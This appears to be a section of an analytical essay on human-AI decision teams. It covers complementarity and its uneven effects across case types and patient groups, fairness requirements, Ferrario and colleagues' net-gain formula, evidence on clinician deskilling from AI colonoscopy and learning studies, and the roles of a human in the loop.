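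Ferrario and colleagues' reliability indicators include whether the team's target and data are fair and whether the institution audits the results for disparities. But a fair process isn't necessarily reliable. A hospital that diagnosed every patient by tossing a coin would treat them all equally, but they would have no good reason to believe their diagnoses.

A reliable process can also be unfair. Suppose Kathryn's doctor, with NarxCare's help, had correctly concluded that she was misusing prescription drugs but refused to listen to her. The conclusion would be credible, but she would still have a legitimate complaint. Miranda Fricker calls this kind of wrong "epistemic injustice", which includes unfairly dismissing what someone says. *Epistemic Injustice and Data Science Tech* (2022) applies the idea to technologies that seem to be working well. The University of Oregon's *UO data ethicist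 cautions against overreliance on algorithms* describes Alvarado's argument that people can suffer such harm even when an algorithm is better than a human at the task.

Some evidence that a team is unfair is also evidence that its answers are less reliable, because the unfairness consists at least partly of errors. If an audit finds that a team makes many more errors with dark-skinned patients, those patients have less reason to believe its diagnoses. If billing codes understate illness among people who can't afford treatment, a team that predicts those codes will underestimate how ill those people are.

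Ferrario and colleagues could reply that reliability means producing *adequate* answers, and that in high-stakes settings an adequate answer must also respect the rules of its field, including rules about acceptable errors. An unfair process could then be unreliable by definition. But this would make "unreliable" less useful to the people who receive the answers. A patient told that a team was unreliable wouldn't know whether to get a second opinion or make a complaint.

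## Can the team improve on average while some people are served worse?

Yes, it can. In the model that Donahue and colleagues use, a team with complementarity will almost always handle some kinds of case worse than the person did alone. This doesn't necessarily make any group of people worse off, because most groups bring a mixture of cases.

### Why some case types don't gain

Donahue and colleagues prove that a team with complementarity can't have a lower loss than the person alone on every type of case. They assume that the team's loss on each type lies between the person's and the AI's. So if the team had a lower loss than the person on every type, the AI would too. But under the same assumption, they show that complementarity is impossible when one member is at least as good as the other on every type.

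The same argument works with the roles reversed, so the team can't lower the loss on every type compared with the AI alone either.

The two-type example from earlier shows who pays for the gain. The types are equally common.

| | Person alone | AI alone | Team | Change from person to team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case type 1 | 1.15 | 0.20 | 0.44 | −0.71 |
| Case type 2 | 0.35 | 0.80 | 0.46 | +0.11 |
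| Average | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.45 | −0.30 |

On type 2, the person is much better than the AI but still gives the AI's advice a quarter of the weight, which raises the loss from 0.35 to 0.46.

Donahue and colleagues summarize the theorem as saying that at least one type does worse than with the person alone, but their proof shows only that at least one type does no better. If the person ignored the AI on type 2, the loss there would stay at 0.35 and the average loss would fall to 0.395. The team would then achieve complementarity without making any type worse off. But the person would have to recognize every type 2 case and give the AI no weight, and few people have the discipline to do that.

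The theorem also doesn't cover teams that beat both members on some type, since the assumption excludes them.

### Groups of people are not case types

Type 2 might be blurry photographs, or an uncommon disease. A social group, such as women or people with dark skin, will usually have some cases of each type. If a share $q$ of a group's cases are type 2, its average losses are

$$L_{\text{person}} = 1.15 - 0.80q, \qquad L_{\text{team}} = 0.44 + 0.02q$$

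The group is worse off with the team only if the second number is larger, which happens when $q$ is more than 0.71/0.82, or about 87%.

| Share of the group's cases that are type 2 | Person alone | AI alone | Team |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.99 | 0.32 | 0.44 |
| 50% | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| 80% | 0.51 | 0.68 | 0.46 |
| 95% | 0.39 | 0.77 | 0.46 |

Suppose half the population belongs to a group with 20% type 2 cases and the other half to a group with 80%. Both groups gain, but one gains about ten times as much. The theorem doesn't apply to groups like these because the team's loss for a mixed group can be lower than both members' losses, as it is in the 50% row.

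People with type 2 cases are still worse off on average, whichever group they belong to. If type 2 is a rare cancer, the patients who have it can reasonably object to a protocol that makes their diagnoses worse, even if they have nothing else in common. Donahue and colleagues therefore seem too quick to say that differences between types may be "innocuous" when they are unrelated to race, gender or similar attributes.

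In dermatology, the mix of cases seems to matter a lot. Several analyses have found that AI systems are less accurate on darker skin, but *Disease Burden over Skin Tone* (2026) finds that skin tone itself has only a small effect in a set of images with biopsy-confirmed diagnoses. It also cites work by Rikhye and colleagues on a remote dermatology system, where the mix of skin conditions, rather than patients' demographics, drove the differences in error. A hospital that finds such a difference needs to know the cause, because training the AI on more images of dark skin may not help if the problem is a disease that the AI handles badly in all patients.

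### When the gap grows

A team can also change the gap between the types it handles best and worst. In the example above, the gap is 0.80 for the person, 0.60 for the AI and 0.02 for the team. Donahue and colleagues give a second example, with three equally common types, in which the gap grows.

| | Person alone | AI alone | Team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case type 1 | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.895 |
| Case type 2 | 0.95 | 0.02 | 0.05 |
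| Case type 3 | 0.15 | 0.45 | 0.255 |
| Average | 0.68 | 0.44 | 0.40 |
| Gap between best and worst | 0.80 | 0.83 | about 0.84 |

This team has complementarity, but its gap is slightly wider than either member's. The gap is wide because type 2 improves so much. Type 1, which the team handles worst, still does a little better than with the person alone. Only type 3, which the person handled best, does worse. A wider gap and a worse result for someone are therefore separate problems, and here they affect different people.

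Donahue and colleagues prove that the team's gap can't exceed the larger of its members' gaps if neither member is better on both the team's worst type and its best type. Suppose the person is better on the worst type and the AI is better on the best. The team's loss is then no higher than the AI's on the worst type and no lower than the AI's on the best type, so the team's gap can't exceed the AI's. In the three-type example, the AI is better on both type 1 and type 2, so this guarantee doesn't apply.

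They add that a team meeting this condition will "never exacerbate unfairness", but this is true only compared with the member whose losses are more uneven. Suppose that, on two equally common types, the person's losses are 0.30 and 0.35, the AI's are 0.70 and 0.10, and the team's are 0.38 and 0.15. The team has complementarity and meets the condition. But if the person used to decide alone, the gap between types has grown from 0.05 to 0.23.

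In this model, complementarity requires some unevenness in the person or the AI. Donahue and colleagues prove that, when the AI is better than the person on average, the person's gap and the AI's gap must add up to more than the complementarity gain. The team can still be very even, as the first example shows.

### What happened to patients

*Deep learning-aided decision support for diagnosis of skin disease across skin tones* (Groh, Badri and colleagues, 2024) found that a fair AI system can make doctors' results less fair. In the experiment, 389 dermatologists and 459 primary-care doctors diagnosed skin diseases from images. Without help, both groups were about four percentage points less accurate on dark skin than on light skin. They then saw a suggestion from an AI system that was about equally accurate on all skin tones.

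The AI's suggestions raised the share of correct leading diagnoses for the eight main diseases from 27% to 36% among dermatologists and from 13% to 22% among primary-care doctors. But the accuracy gap between light and dark skin widened by about five percentage points among primary-care doctors and did not widen significantly among dermatologists. Groh and colleagues suggest that primary-care doctors may not know which of the AI's suggestions they can rule out on dark skin, though they didn't test this.

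The AI alone was right 47% of the time, so these teams had augmentation but not complementarity. An institution therefore has to measure the results of the doctors who use the AI, because giving up on complementarity or checking the AI alone for bias isn't enough to avoid the problem.

Generalizing from one experiment would be risky. *Diagnostic accuracy in dermatology across skin tones* (Ding, Chin and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 16 studies of doctors and medical students. Diagnoses were less accurate on darker skin in 11 studies, more accurate in 3, and not significantly different in 2. The reviewers rated the certainty of this evidence as very low. Groh and colleagues' study was the only one of the 16 that tested AI assistance.

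Other medical studies found that groups gained about equally. In *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial*, Goh, Bunning and colleagues (2025) had 50 doctors watch a video of an actor describing chest pain. Half saw a white man and half saw a Black woman, both reading the same script. The doctors answered four questions about the patient's risk, the urgency of referral, and treatment. After each answer, they got advice from the language model GPT-4 and could change their answer. Scores rose from 47% to 65% among doctors who saw the white man and from 63% to 80% among those who saw the Black woman.

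The advice therefore barely changed the gap between the two patients, which went from 16 points to 15. Goh and colleagues conclude that AI assistance can improve care without worsening bias. Their experiment only weakly supports such a general claim, because it used a single medical case. Doctors in both groups also saw the same prepared advice for two of the four questions, which made unequal gains less likely.

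*Artificial intelligence–assisted breast ultrasound* found that AI support helped radiologists about equally with younger and older women. The radiologists' ability to tell cancers from harmless growths, on a scale where 1 is perfect, rose from 0.906 to 0.946 for women under 50 and from 0.911 to 0.953 for older women.

### What happened in hiring and parole decisions

In hiring, people sometimes adopt the AI's bias and sometimes correct it. Wilson, Sim and colleagues (*No Thoughts Just AI*, 2025) asked 528 people to choose three of five similarly qualified job candidates to interview. Names and memberships on the résumés signaled each candidate's race. Without AI, or with neutral AI recommendations, people chose white and non-white candidates at equal rates. When the simulated AI favored one race, people favored it too, up to 90% of the time. Even people who thought the recommendations were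 poor sometimes followed them.

Professional recruiters did better in a study of Denmark's largest job portal, Jobindex. Kaya and Bogers (2026), in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, compared how often recruiters contacted women and men in its database about a job. A woman's chance of being contacted was 81% of a man's when recruiters searched alone, and 85% when they looked at the AI's recommendations first and then searched for more candidates. It would have been 70% if they had contacted only the AI's top recommendations. On this measure, the team was fairer than either the recruiters or the AI alone.

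Recruiters corrected some of the imbalance in the AI's list, but most of the improvement came from their own searches afterwards. The figure was 79% among candidates they contacted from the list and 88% among those they found later. Wilson and colleagues' participants could not search further, which may help explain why they followed the AI so closely.

But the Danish recruiters chose which jobs to use the AI for, often based on how difficult the job seemed. The difference between 81% and 85% could therefore be due to the jobs rather than the AI. The comparison also includes everyone in the database, whatever their qualifications, so equal contact rates aren't necessarily the right target.

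Explanations of the AI's bias might help people correct it, but the evidence is poor. In *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (Daish, Dix and colleagues, 2026), 48 members of the public made mock parole decisions. The average difference between a participant's accuracy for Black and white candidates was 27 points without AI, 17 points with AI advice, and 11 points when a chart of the AI's possible racial bias accompanied the advice. Overall accuracy stayed at about 60%.

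Participants made 8 decisions without AI, 16 with advice and 32 with the chart, and small samples produce large gaps by chance. Someone who was right 60% of the time, regardless of race, would show an average gap of about 27 points over 8 decisions, 19 over 16 and 14 over 32. The gaps in the experiment are close to these. The improvement Daish and colleagues report is therefore roughly what would happen if nobody was biased to begin with, although they had concluded from a simulation beforehand that the different numbers of decisions wouldn't matter.

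### Three requirements and what they forbid

Ferrario and colleagues ask evaluators to report errors for each relevant group and to consider whether their fairness criterion suits the task, but they don't recommend a criterion. In *Enhancing Fairness, Justice and Accuracy of Hybrid Human-AI Decisions*, Daish, Roach and Dix point out that mathematical definitions of fairness conflict with one another, so someone has to choose between them.

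An institution could require that no group do worse than it does now, that the gap between groups stay below a cap, or that every group receive a minimum standard. Suppose a hospital is considering four protocols. Its cap is a gap in error rates of 4 percentage points, and its minimum standard is an error rate of at most 10%.

| | Larger group's errors | Smaller group's errors | No group worse than now? | Gap within 4 points? | No group above 10%? |
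|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors alone (now) | 6% | 12% | | No | No |
| Protocol 1 | 2% | 11% | Yes | No | No |
| Protocol 2 | 3% | 9% | Yes | No | Yes |
| Protocol 3 | 7% | 9% | No | Yes | Yes |
| Protocol 4 | 12% | 12% | No | Yes | No |

**No group worse than now.** This rule forbids protocols 3 and 4. It prevents a hospital from harming one group's health to benefit another, but it also protects existing advantages. For example, it forbids protocol 3, which would lower the smaller group's error rate by 3 points and raise the larger group's by 1 point, even though the larger group would still have the lower error rate.

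The rule becomes far stricter if a hospital applies it to case types instead of groups. Under Donahue and colleagues' assumption, the rule would then forbid complementarity unless the person completely ignored the AI on every type where the person was better. They suggest that some institutions may prefer to give up complementarity, while others could accept it and support whoever loses in another way.

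*Multi-Round Human-AI Collaboration with User-Specified Requirements* (2026) applies the idea to single cases. It sets one target for "counterfactual harm", in which the AI leads people to lose a correct answer they already had, and another for complementarity, in which it helps them recover an answer they had missed. In an online experiment, a stricter complementarity target led people to recover more answers. The stricter of the two harm targets was 5%, which is more realistic than forbidding all harm. But even if the overall rate is low, the harm could fall mostly on one group, so a hospital would also need to check the rate for each group.

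A **cap on the gap** forbids protocols 1 and 2, although both are better than the present for everyone. It allows protocol 4, which helps nobody and doubles the larger group's errors. Philosophers call this the *levelling-down* objection, because a rule based only on equality can be satisfied by making some people worse off. In practice, a clinic that forbade any widening of the gap would have rejected the AI system that Groh and colleagues gave to primary-care doctors, even though those doctors also became more accurate on dark skin.

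A cap makes more sense when people compete for the same thing. Jobindex tells its recruiters to contact between 15 and 25 candidates for each job, so contacting one person can mean leaving out another. The "80% rule" in US employment guidelines is a cap of this kind, under which one group's selection rate should be at least 80% of another's. The Danish recruiters meet that standard with or without the AI, but the AI alone does not. Kaya and Bogers use the rule only as an illustration, since it comes from American practice.

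**A minimum for the worst-off group.** The 10% limit rules out protocols 1 and 4. It focuses on the people who face the most errors, and the hospital can't meet it by making others worse off. But it ignores differences between protocols that meet it. The larger group's error rate could rise from 6% to 10% without breaking the rule, and the rule would give the hospital no reason to prefer protocol 2 to protocol 3.

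For diagnosis, it seems best to combine the minimum standard with the rule that no group may do worse than now. One patient's correct diagnosis takes nothing away from another patient, so there is little reason to refuse an improvement just because someone else gains more. In the example, only protocol 2 meets both requirements. The hospital should still investigate the 6-point gap under protocol 2, which may mean that the smaller group could gain more from better training or a better AI system.

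These requirements are useful only when there is enough data about each group. When the US Food and Drug Administration authorized the first AI device for detecting skin cancer in primary care in 2024, it warned that evidence was limited on how many cancers the device catches on darker skin, as the commentary *Man, Machine, or Both?* notes. A clinic that bought the device would have to collect its own results to tell whether patients with darker skin were better or worse off.

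## When is the gain worth the time, effort and loss of skill?

A gain in accuracy is worth its cost when the errors it prevents matter more than the time, effort and skill that people give up to get it. Ferrario and colleagues turn this into a formula. They call the complementarity gain the *gross gain*, and subtract a charge for the cost of interaction, such as reviewing cases, getting second opinions and documenting decisions:

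$$\text{net gain} = \text{gross gain} - \lambda \times \text{cost}$$

The exchange rate λ is the smallest reduction in error that an institution requires for each hour of staff time, or other unit of cost. Complementarity is *efficient* when the net gain is positive, which happens when

$$\frac{\text{gross gain}}{\text{cost}} > \lambda$$

Suppose doctors alone misdiagnose 6% of cases and an AI system alone misdiagnoses 9%. Together they misdiagnose 5%, but each case takes the doctor three minutes longer. Over 1,000 cases, the team makes 10 fewer errors than the doctors alone and takes 50 more hours, so it prevents 0.2 errors per extra hour. A hospital with a λ of 0.1 would count the 50 hours as 5 errors, for a net gain of 5. With a λ of 0.3, the hours would count as 15 errors, for a net loss of 5.

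### Setting the exchange rate

Ferrario and colleagues suggest three ways to set λ. One is to take it from an existing policy. For example, a hospital may already require that each added minute of expert review reduce error by some minimum amount, and that minimum is λ. This is simple, but it doesn't help a hospital that still has to decide what the minimum should be.

Another way to set λ is to borrow from health economics. Some health services limit what they will pay for a quality-adjusted life year (QALY), equivalent to one year in full health. If a service pays up to 30,000 per QALY and avoiding an error gives a patient 0.1 QALYs on average, an avoided error is worth 3,000. If an hour of a doctor's time is worth 100, λ is 100/3,000, or about 0.03 errors per hour.

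The remaining option, consultation, suits decisions that need public support. Whichever method an institution uses, Ferrario and colleagues want it to publish λ, explain the choice and review it regularly.

The calculation with QALYs shows what λ amounts to. The extra time is worthwhile if the errors it prevents are worth more than the hours it takes, so

$$\lambda = \frac{\text{value of an hour}}{\text{value of an avoided error}}$$

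If an hour is valued at 100 and an error at 1,000, λ is 0.1. The team in the example then uses time worth 5,000 to prevent errors worth 10,000. If each error were ten times as serious, λ would fall to 0.01, and the hospital should accept much smaller gains per hour.

Ferrario and colleagues instead associate high values of λ with "high-risk institutions such as hospitals" and low values with training or low-stakes work. This seems backwards unless staff time is also much more valuable in the hospital. Suppose an office values an hour at 30 and an avoided error at 100, so its λ is 0.3. A hospital that values an avoided error at 10,000 would have a higher λ only if it valued an hour of its doctors' time at more than 3,000.

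An hour of a doctor's time is worth whatever the doctor would otherwise have done with it, which may be far more than the doctor's pay if an emergency patient has to wait. Ferrario and colleagues say they mean settings where interaction is a heavy burden, and Clarice's forensic laboratory, where extra checking delays hearings, fits that description. But a hospital that set λ high merely because its errors were grave would be less willing to prevent those errors.

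### Matching the gain to the cost

The gain and the cost in the formula must also be either both totals or both averages per case. Ferrario and colleagues' examples of loss include mean squared error, which is an average per case, but they define cost as the resources used over a whole dataset. In the example, the average gain is 0.01 errors avoided per case and the total cost is 50 hours, a ratio of 0.0002. With 10,000 cases, the average gain would still be 0.01 but the total cost would be 500 hours, so the same protocol would look one-tenth as efficient. Using totals for both (10 errors and 50 hours) or averages for both (0.01 errors and 0.05 hours) avoids this problem and gives 0.2 errors avoided per hour.

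The time, effort and loss of skill should also be measured relative to the alternative. Suppose a doctor spends 10 minutes on a case alone and 13 minutes with the AI. If the alternative is the doctor alone, the extra time is 3 minutes. Now suppose the error rates were reversed, so that the AI alone erred on 6% of cases and the doctor alone on 9%. The alternative would then be the AI alone, which takes almost none of the doctor's time, so the extra time would be the full 13 minutes. The team would still prevent 10 errors per 1,000 cases, but it would take about 217 hours to do so, or 0.05 errors prevented per hour, which is too few for a hospital with a λ of 0.1. If the law rules out using the AI alone, the hospital should measure both the gain and the extra time against the doctor alone.

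Sometimes AI support improves results and also reduces work. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) describes MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 women to AI-supported mammogram reading or standard double reading. AI support raised cancer detection from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000 women and cut the reading workload by 44%. It was better on both measures, so a hospital comparing the two methods on them doesn't need an exchange rate between detection and workload. But the trial didn't compare radiologists using AI with the AI alone, so it can't show complementarity, and Ferrario and colleagues define net gain only for teams that achieve complementarity. A hospital would do better to apply the formula to its gain over whatever it would otherwise do.

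### Effort that a clock doesn't measure

Some software for colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a camera, marks possible polyps on the screen while the doctor looks for them. When the US Veterans Health Administration (VA) introduced it, the time doctors spent inspecting the bowel did not change significantly, according to GI & Hepatology News' *AI colonoscopy tool boosts adenoma detection in VA network, study finds*. But doctors had other concerns. Of the 124 who answered a survey, half thought the system gave too many false alerts and a quarter worried about relying on it too much, though nearly 78% liked using it.

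Checking an AI's answers can also become harder as people do less of the work themselves. *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (2026) surveyed people in three waves as their use of AI grew. Their reported confidence in checking answers to difficult problems fell from 85.7% to 68.1%. This is weak evidence of lost ability, because people may have become more realistic about what they could check.

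### Do experienced doctors lose skill?

The most prominent evidence that using AI can erode skill is *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025). They studied 19 endoscopists who had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and worked at four Polish centers. In late 2021, the centers introduced AI that marks polyps, and switched it on or off depending on the day.

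The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before AI was introduced with those done without it in the three months after. The adenoma detection rate is the share of colonoscopies that find at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer. It fell from 28.4% of 795 colonoscopies to 22.4% of 648. The 95% confidence interval for the drop runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, and adjusting for patients' age and sex barely changed the result.

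AI may not have caused the drop. The study had no comparison group of centers without AI, and Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening program in January 2022, which freed the centers to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 before AI was introduced to 1,382 afterwards, including those done with AI. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggests that a heavier workload could explain the lower detection rate. Osmani also doubts that doctors with an average of more than 27 years' experience could lose their skill in three months, and thinks they may have changed their habits instead.

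A change of habits is plausible. In a letter responding to the study, Asaf Levartovsky and Uri Kopylov cite an experiment in which endoscopists' eyes moved over less of the image when they had AI, perhaps because they were waiting for it to mark something. In another letter, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) suggest that doctors may shift their attention to other tasks, such as exposing more of the bowel wall. They think this is safe only if institutions preserve the skills doctors need when the AI is absent or wrong. Budzyń and two co-authors replied that their study was meant only to generate hypotheses.

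A Norwegian trial tested whether the effect lasts. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it, and after they stopped using it. The figures are the shares of colonoscopies in which the endoscopists found a polyp at least 5 mm across.

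| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced endoscopists | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced endoscopists | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group's results after using AI differed significantly from its results before. Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped, so any loss of skill may be temporary. But the Norwegian trial can't rule out a lasting loss. Its confidence interval for the experienced doctors includes a drop of about five points, and the inexperienced doctors were gaining practice throughout, which could have hidden a loss.

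*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025) found that the adenoma detection rate without AI did not decline over three years at a Japanese center that used AI in half of its endoscopy units. But a letter about these results, *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), points out that doctors found larger adenomas and invasive cancers more often without AI than with it, and suggests that AI may distract doctors with trivial growths. If so, a hospital that tracked only the overall detection rate could fail to notice that its doctors were finding fewer serious growths.

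A much larger American study found no such difference in cancer detection. Dominitz, Gawron and McKee (2026), in *Impact of Availability of Computer-Aided Detection Devices on Adenoma Detection During Colonoscopy*, compare 42 VA facilities randomly chosen to receive AI with 97 controls. The adenoma detection rate rose from 50.7% to 54.9% at the facilities with AI and fell from 51.8% to 51.1% at the controls. The study didn't test how well doctors who had used AI performed without it, and possible loss of skill "remains undetermined", according to its abstract.

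Sánchez classes findings like the Polish one as a "signal", meaning they rest on a single study or a design open to other explanations. That seems right. Doctors who regularly use AI may search less carefully on days without it, but there is little evidence yet that they permanently lose the ability.

### Learning with AI

Beginners instead risk never acquiring the skill. The evidence here is stronger because several researchers have run randomized experiments. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) describes one by Bastani and colleagues with roughly 1,000 high-school students. Students with unrestricted access to GPT-4 did 48% better in math practice, but then did 17% worse than other students on an exam without it. A version that worked more like a tutor largely removed the harm, according to *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026).

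Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, found that people did worse on their own after only about 10 minutes of AI help. Participants solved fraction problems with or without an AI assistant, and then everyone solved three more without it. Those who had used AI got 57% right, compared with 74% for the others. Part of that gap may have arisen because the researchers screened out weak participants with a check that some could pass by copying the AI's answers. In a second experiment, they based exclusions on a test taken before anyone had AI. The gap shrank to 71% against 77% but remained statistically significant.

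In the second experiment, the loss appeared mainly among people who asked the AI for answers. They got 65% right afterwards, while people who asked for hints got 76%, about the same as the control group. Participants chose how to use the AI, so those who asked for answers may have differed in other ways, although the groups had similar scores beforehand. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) finds the same pattern across other studies, where effects on unaided ability range from clearly negative to clearly positive depending on whether the person or the AI does the thinking. The paper describes this explanation as strong but not yet established.

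A high team score doesn't show that the person is learning. In a board game experiment, *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026) found that people who did better with AI tended to do worse without it. In a logic puzzle experiment, *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) found that people did worse alone than their performance with AI suggested.

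In *Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes*, Aouad, Lykouris and Zhong (2026) use a mathematical model to show how better AI could eventually make people less productive. Output in the model depends on a person's effort and skill and on the AI's help. When the help improves, people put in less effort, and because they learn through effort, fewer of them become highly skilled. Better AI still raises output at any given level of skill, but if skill falls far enough across the workforce, average output falls too. They show that this can happen but don't estimate how often it does.

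Lost skill may also be hard to regain. *Skill erosion, individual memory and the reversibility of AI adoption* (2026) describes earlier models in which a population can settle into either high skill with little AI use or low skill with heavy AI use, depending on its history. If a hospital's doctors have lost skill and use AI heavily, switching it off won't immediately restore their earlier performance.

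### A baseline that moves

Loss of skill is a drawback of using AI, and it can also inflate the measured gain. Suppose the team from the first example keeps using its AI system for two years, and its members get worse at working alone. The team can then look better by comparison, even if its own performance hasn't improved.

| | Before adoption | Two years later |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors alone | 6% | 8% |
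| AI alone | 9% | 9% |
| Team | 5% | 5.7% |
| Complementarity gain | 1 point | 2.3 points |

The team now makes more errors because less skilled doctors correct fewer of the AI's mistakes, but its complementarity gain has more than doubled. Compared with today's doctors, the team prevents 23 errors per 1,000 cases in 50 extra hours, or 0.46 per hour. Compared with the same doctors two years earlier, it prevents only 3 errors, or 0.06 per hour. With a λ of 0.1, the team passes the first comparison but fails the second.

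Loss of skill can inflate the complementarity gain only while the doctors are better than the AI. Once they become worse, the benchmark is the AI's performance alone, which further loss of skill doesn't lower. Measures of augmentation compare the team only with the unaided person, so loss of skill can continue to inflate them.

After the Polish centers introduced AI, the detection rate was 25.3% with it and 22.4% without it, so AI seemed to help by about 3 points. But before the centers had AI, their doctors had achieved 28.4%. The rate with AI was therefore lower than the original rate, though the difference was not statistically significant. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that some randomized trials may have exaggerated the benefits of AI in the same way, because the doctors in their control groups had been using it too.

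The VA study avoids this problem by comparing facilities that had AI with facilities that didn't. Its result suggests that AI's benefit in colonoscopy isn't due only to worse unaided performance. Most experiments on human-AI teams can't detect the problem because they last a single session.

The right baseline depends on the decision. A hospital deciding whether to adopt AI should compare doctors working with AI to doctors who haven't used it. A hospital deciding whether to stop using AI needs to know how well its doctors would do without it, including how quickly they would recover any lost skill. Their performance on an occasional day without AI may understate this. Hospitals should measure unaided performance before adoption, because they can't do so later. Keeping some sites without AI would also help, since doctors' results can change for other reasons. That will be harder at the VA,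 which has decided to buy the devices for all its facilities.

### Paying to keep skills

As AI becomes more reliable, people need their own skills less often but also have fewer chances to practice them. *Managing the Human Fallback* (2026) therefore treats keeping workers involved as an investment. When less skilled workers do more of a task themselves, they produce less now but become more capable later.

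van de Sande and colleagues recommend regular practice with the AI switched off, either in routine work or in simulations, and separate audits of doctors' performance with and without it. Suppose the hospital in the example turned off its AI for 100 of every 1,000 cases, and that this was enough to prevent any loss of skill. It would make 6 errors in those 100 cases and 45 in the other 900, for a total of 51. Without the practice, it would make 57 after two years. But the patients seen without AI would bear a slightly higher risk for the benefit of later patients.

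Simulations avoid that problem but take time, which counts against the gain. If 20 hours of simulation per 1,000 cases kept the team's error rate at 5% instead of 5.7%, they would prevent 7 errors, or 0.35 per hour, well above a λ of 0.1. Levartovsky and Kopylov also recommend sessions without AI for trainees, but warn that current guidelines for training with AI rest on little evidence. A hospital would have to test its doctors regularly without the AI to find out how much practice is enough.

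## If the AI does better alone, why keep a person involved?

Donahue and colleagues proved that if an AI system is at least as good as a person on every kind of case, a person who only blends the AI's answers with their own can't improve on the AI's accuracy. Any reason to keep the person involved must then be something other than accuracy, and it may have to outweigh some extra errors. With Team B from earlier, the AI alone errs on 2% of cases and the team on 2.2%, so keeping the person adds 20 errors per 10,000 cases.

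In *Humans in the Loop* (2023), law professors Crootof, Kaminski and Price list nine roles that lawmakers might want a person to play in an automated decision. Correcting errors is only one of them. A person might also take over when the system fails, answer for the decision, give reasons for it, protect the dignity of those affected, or slow the process down.

Crootof and colleagues complain that policymakers rarely specify which role they want a person to play, although each role requires different powers. Someone who corrects errors must be able to change the result, while someone who explains the result only needs to understand it. If the explainer leaves the AI's answers alone, they add none of the 20 errors.

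A hospital should also check that the AI is better on every kind of case, since the hospital may have tested it only on common ones. For example, a system that calculates the risk of an operation might assume that the patient can be given blood transfusions. A doctor who knows that the patient is a Jehovah's Witness and refuses transfusions will see that the calculation doesn't apply.

### Taking over when the system fails

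An AI system that does better alone on ordinary days may still break down or go wrong after an update. Suppose that on a faulty day it errs on 30% of cases, while a doctor who notices the fault and works alone errs on 6%. With Team B's figures, involving the doctor raises the error rate by 0.2 percentage points on each ordinary day and lowers it by 24 points on each faulty one. This reduces total errors if there are more than about 3 faulty days a year. If the doctor notices only half of the faults, the threshold rises to about 6 days, and if the doctor notices one in ten, it rises to 28.

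The doctor must therefore be able to notice a fault, take control and still do the work unaided. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) describes a sudden handover that went badly. In 2009, ice blocked the airspeed sensors on Air France Flight 447, and the autopilot returned control to the pilots. The two junior pilots had spent most of their flying hours in highly automated Airbuses. One of them raised the plane's nose, although the correct response to a stall is to lower it. The plane hit the Atlantic less than four and a half minutes after the sensors froze, killing all 228 people on board.

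Elish accepts that automation has made flying much safer overall, so the crash is mainly an argument for preparing people better. American railroad rules try to do this. According to Crootof and colleagues, the rules require designers of systems that stop trains automatically to keep the operator aware of what is happening and actively involved for at least 30 minutes at a time.

A hospital could instead keep doctors on call and have them practice without the AI. Apart from the practice cases, it would get the AI's 2% error rate on ordinary days. But doctors who never look at the AI's answers are unlikely to notice a subtle fault, so the hospital would also have to audit a sample of cases. Having doctors review every case causes extra errors, so resilience justifies it only if the review catches enough faults that audits would miss.

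### Answering for the decision

Officials may blame an algorithm to avoid responsibility for an unpopular decision. If a person has the final say, there is someone to question, sue or dismiss. Crootof and colleagues think it can be legitimate to hold that person responsible, provided the person has "the power, information, judgment, and time" to make the decision.

Many people in this role don't have all four. The company behind NarxCare, the drug-misuse software, insists that its score doesn't replace a doctor's diagnosis. But a doctor who overrules a high score risks prosecution for overprescribing, and so has a strong reason to follow the score despite being formally in charge.

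Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for a system they barely control. A car's crumple zone protects the driver, but here the technology is protected at the operator's expense. In March 2018, a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. The local police chief soon suggested that Uber was probably not at fault and did not rule out charges against the safety driver, who had been looking down before the impact. Federal investigators later reported that the software had misclassified the pedestrian and that Uber's self-driving mode disabled the car's own emergency braking. The driver may well have deserved some blame, but other people had decided how the software and brakes would work.

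Operators don't always take the blame. After the Therac-25 radiation overdoses, patients sued the manufacturer. Elish thinks the operators avoided blame partly because the accidents became public nearly two years after the first overdose, when months of investigation had traced the fault to the manufacturer. The operators also couldn't tell that the machine had malfunctioned unless patients reported pain.

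The Therac-25 case suggests that people can be held accountable without anyone reviewing each decision. A hospital can make a named manager responsible for choosing and monitoring its AI system, and courts can hold developers liable. This is difficult because contracts often limit developers' liability and the origin of a fault can be hard to trace. *Humans Outside the Loop* proposes shifting liability from the person in the loop toward the people outside it. That seems better than accepting more misdiagnoses so that a doctor can be blamed. In diagnosis, the need to hold someone accountable justifies almost no loss of accuracy.

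### Giving reasons

People who are refused parole or fired need to know why before they can decide whether to challenge the outcome. AI systems often can't give a satisfying reason. A person may be able to, but only if they understand what the AI's answer was based on. Otherwise they are making up the explanation afterwards.

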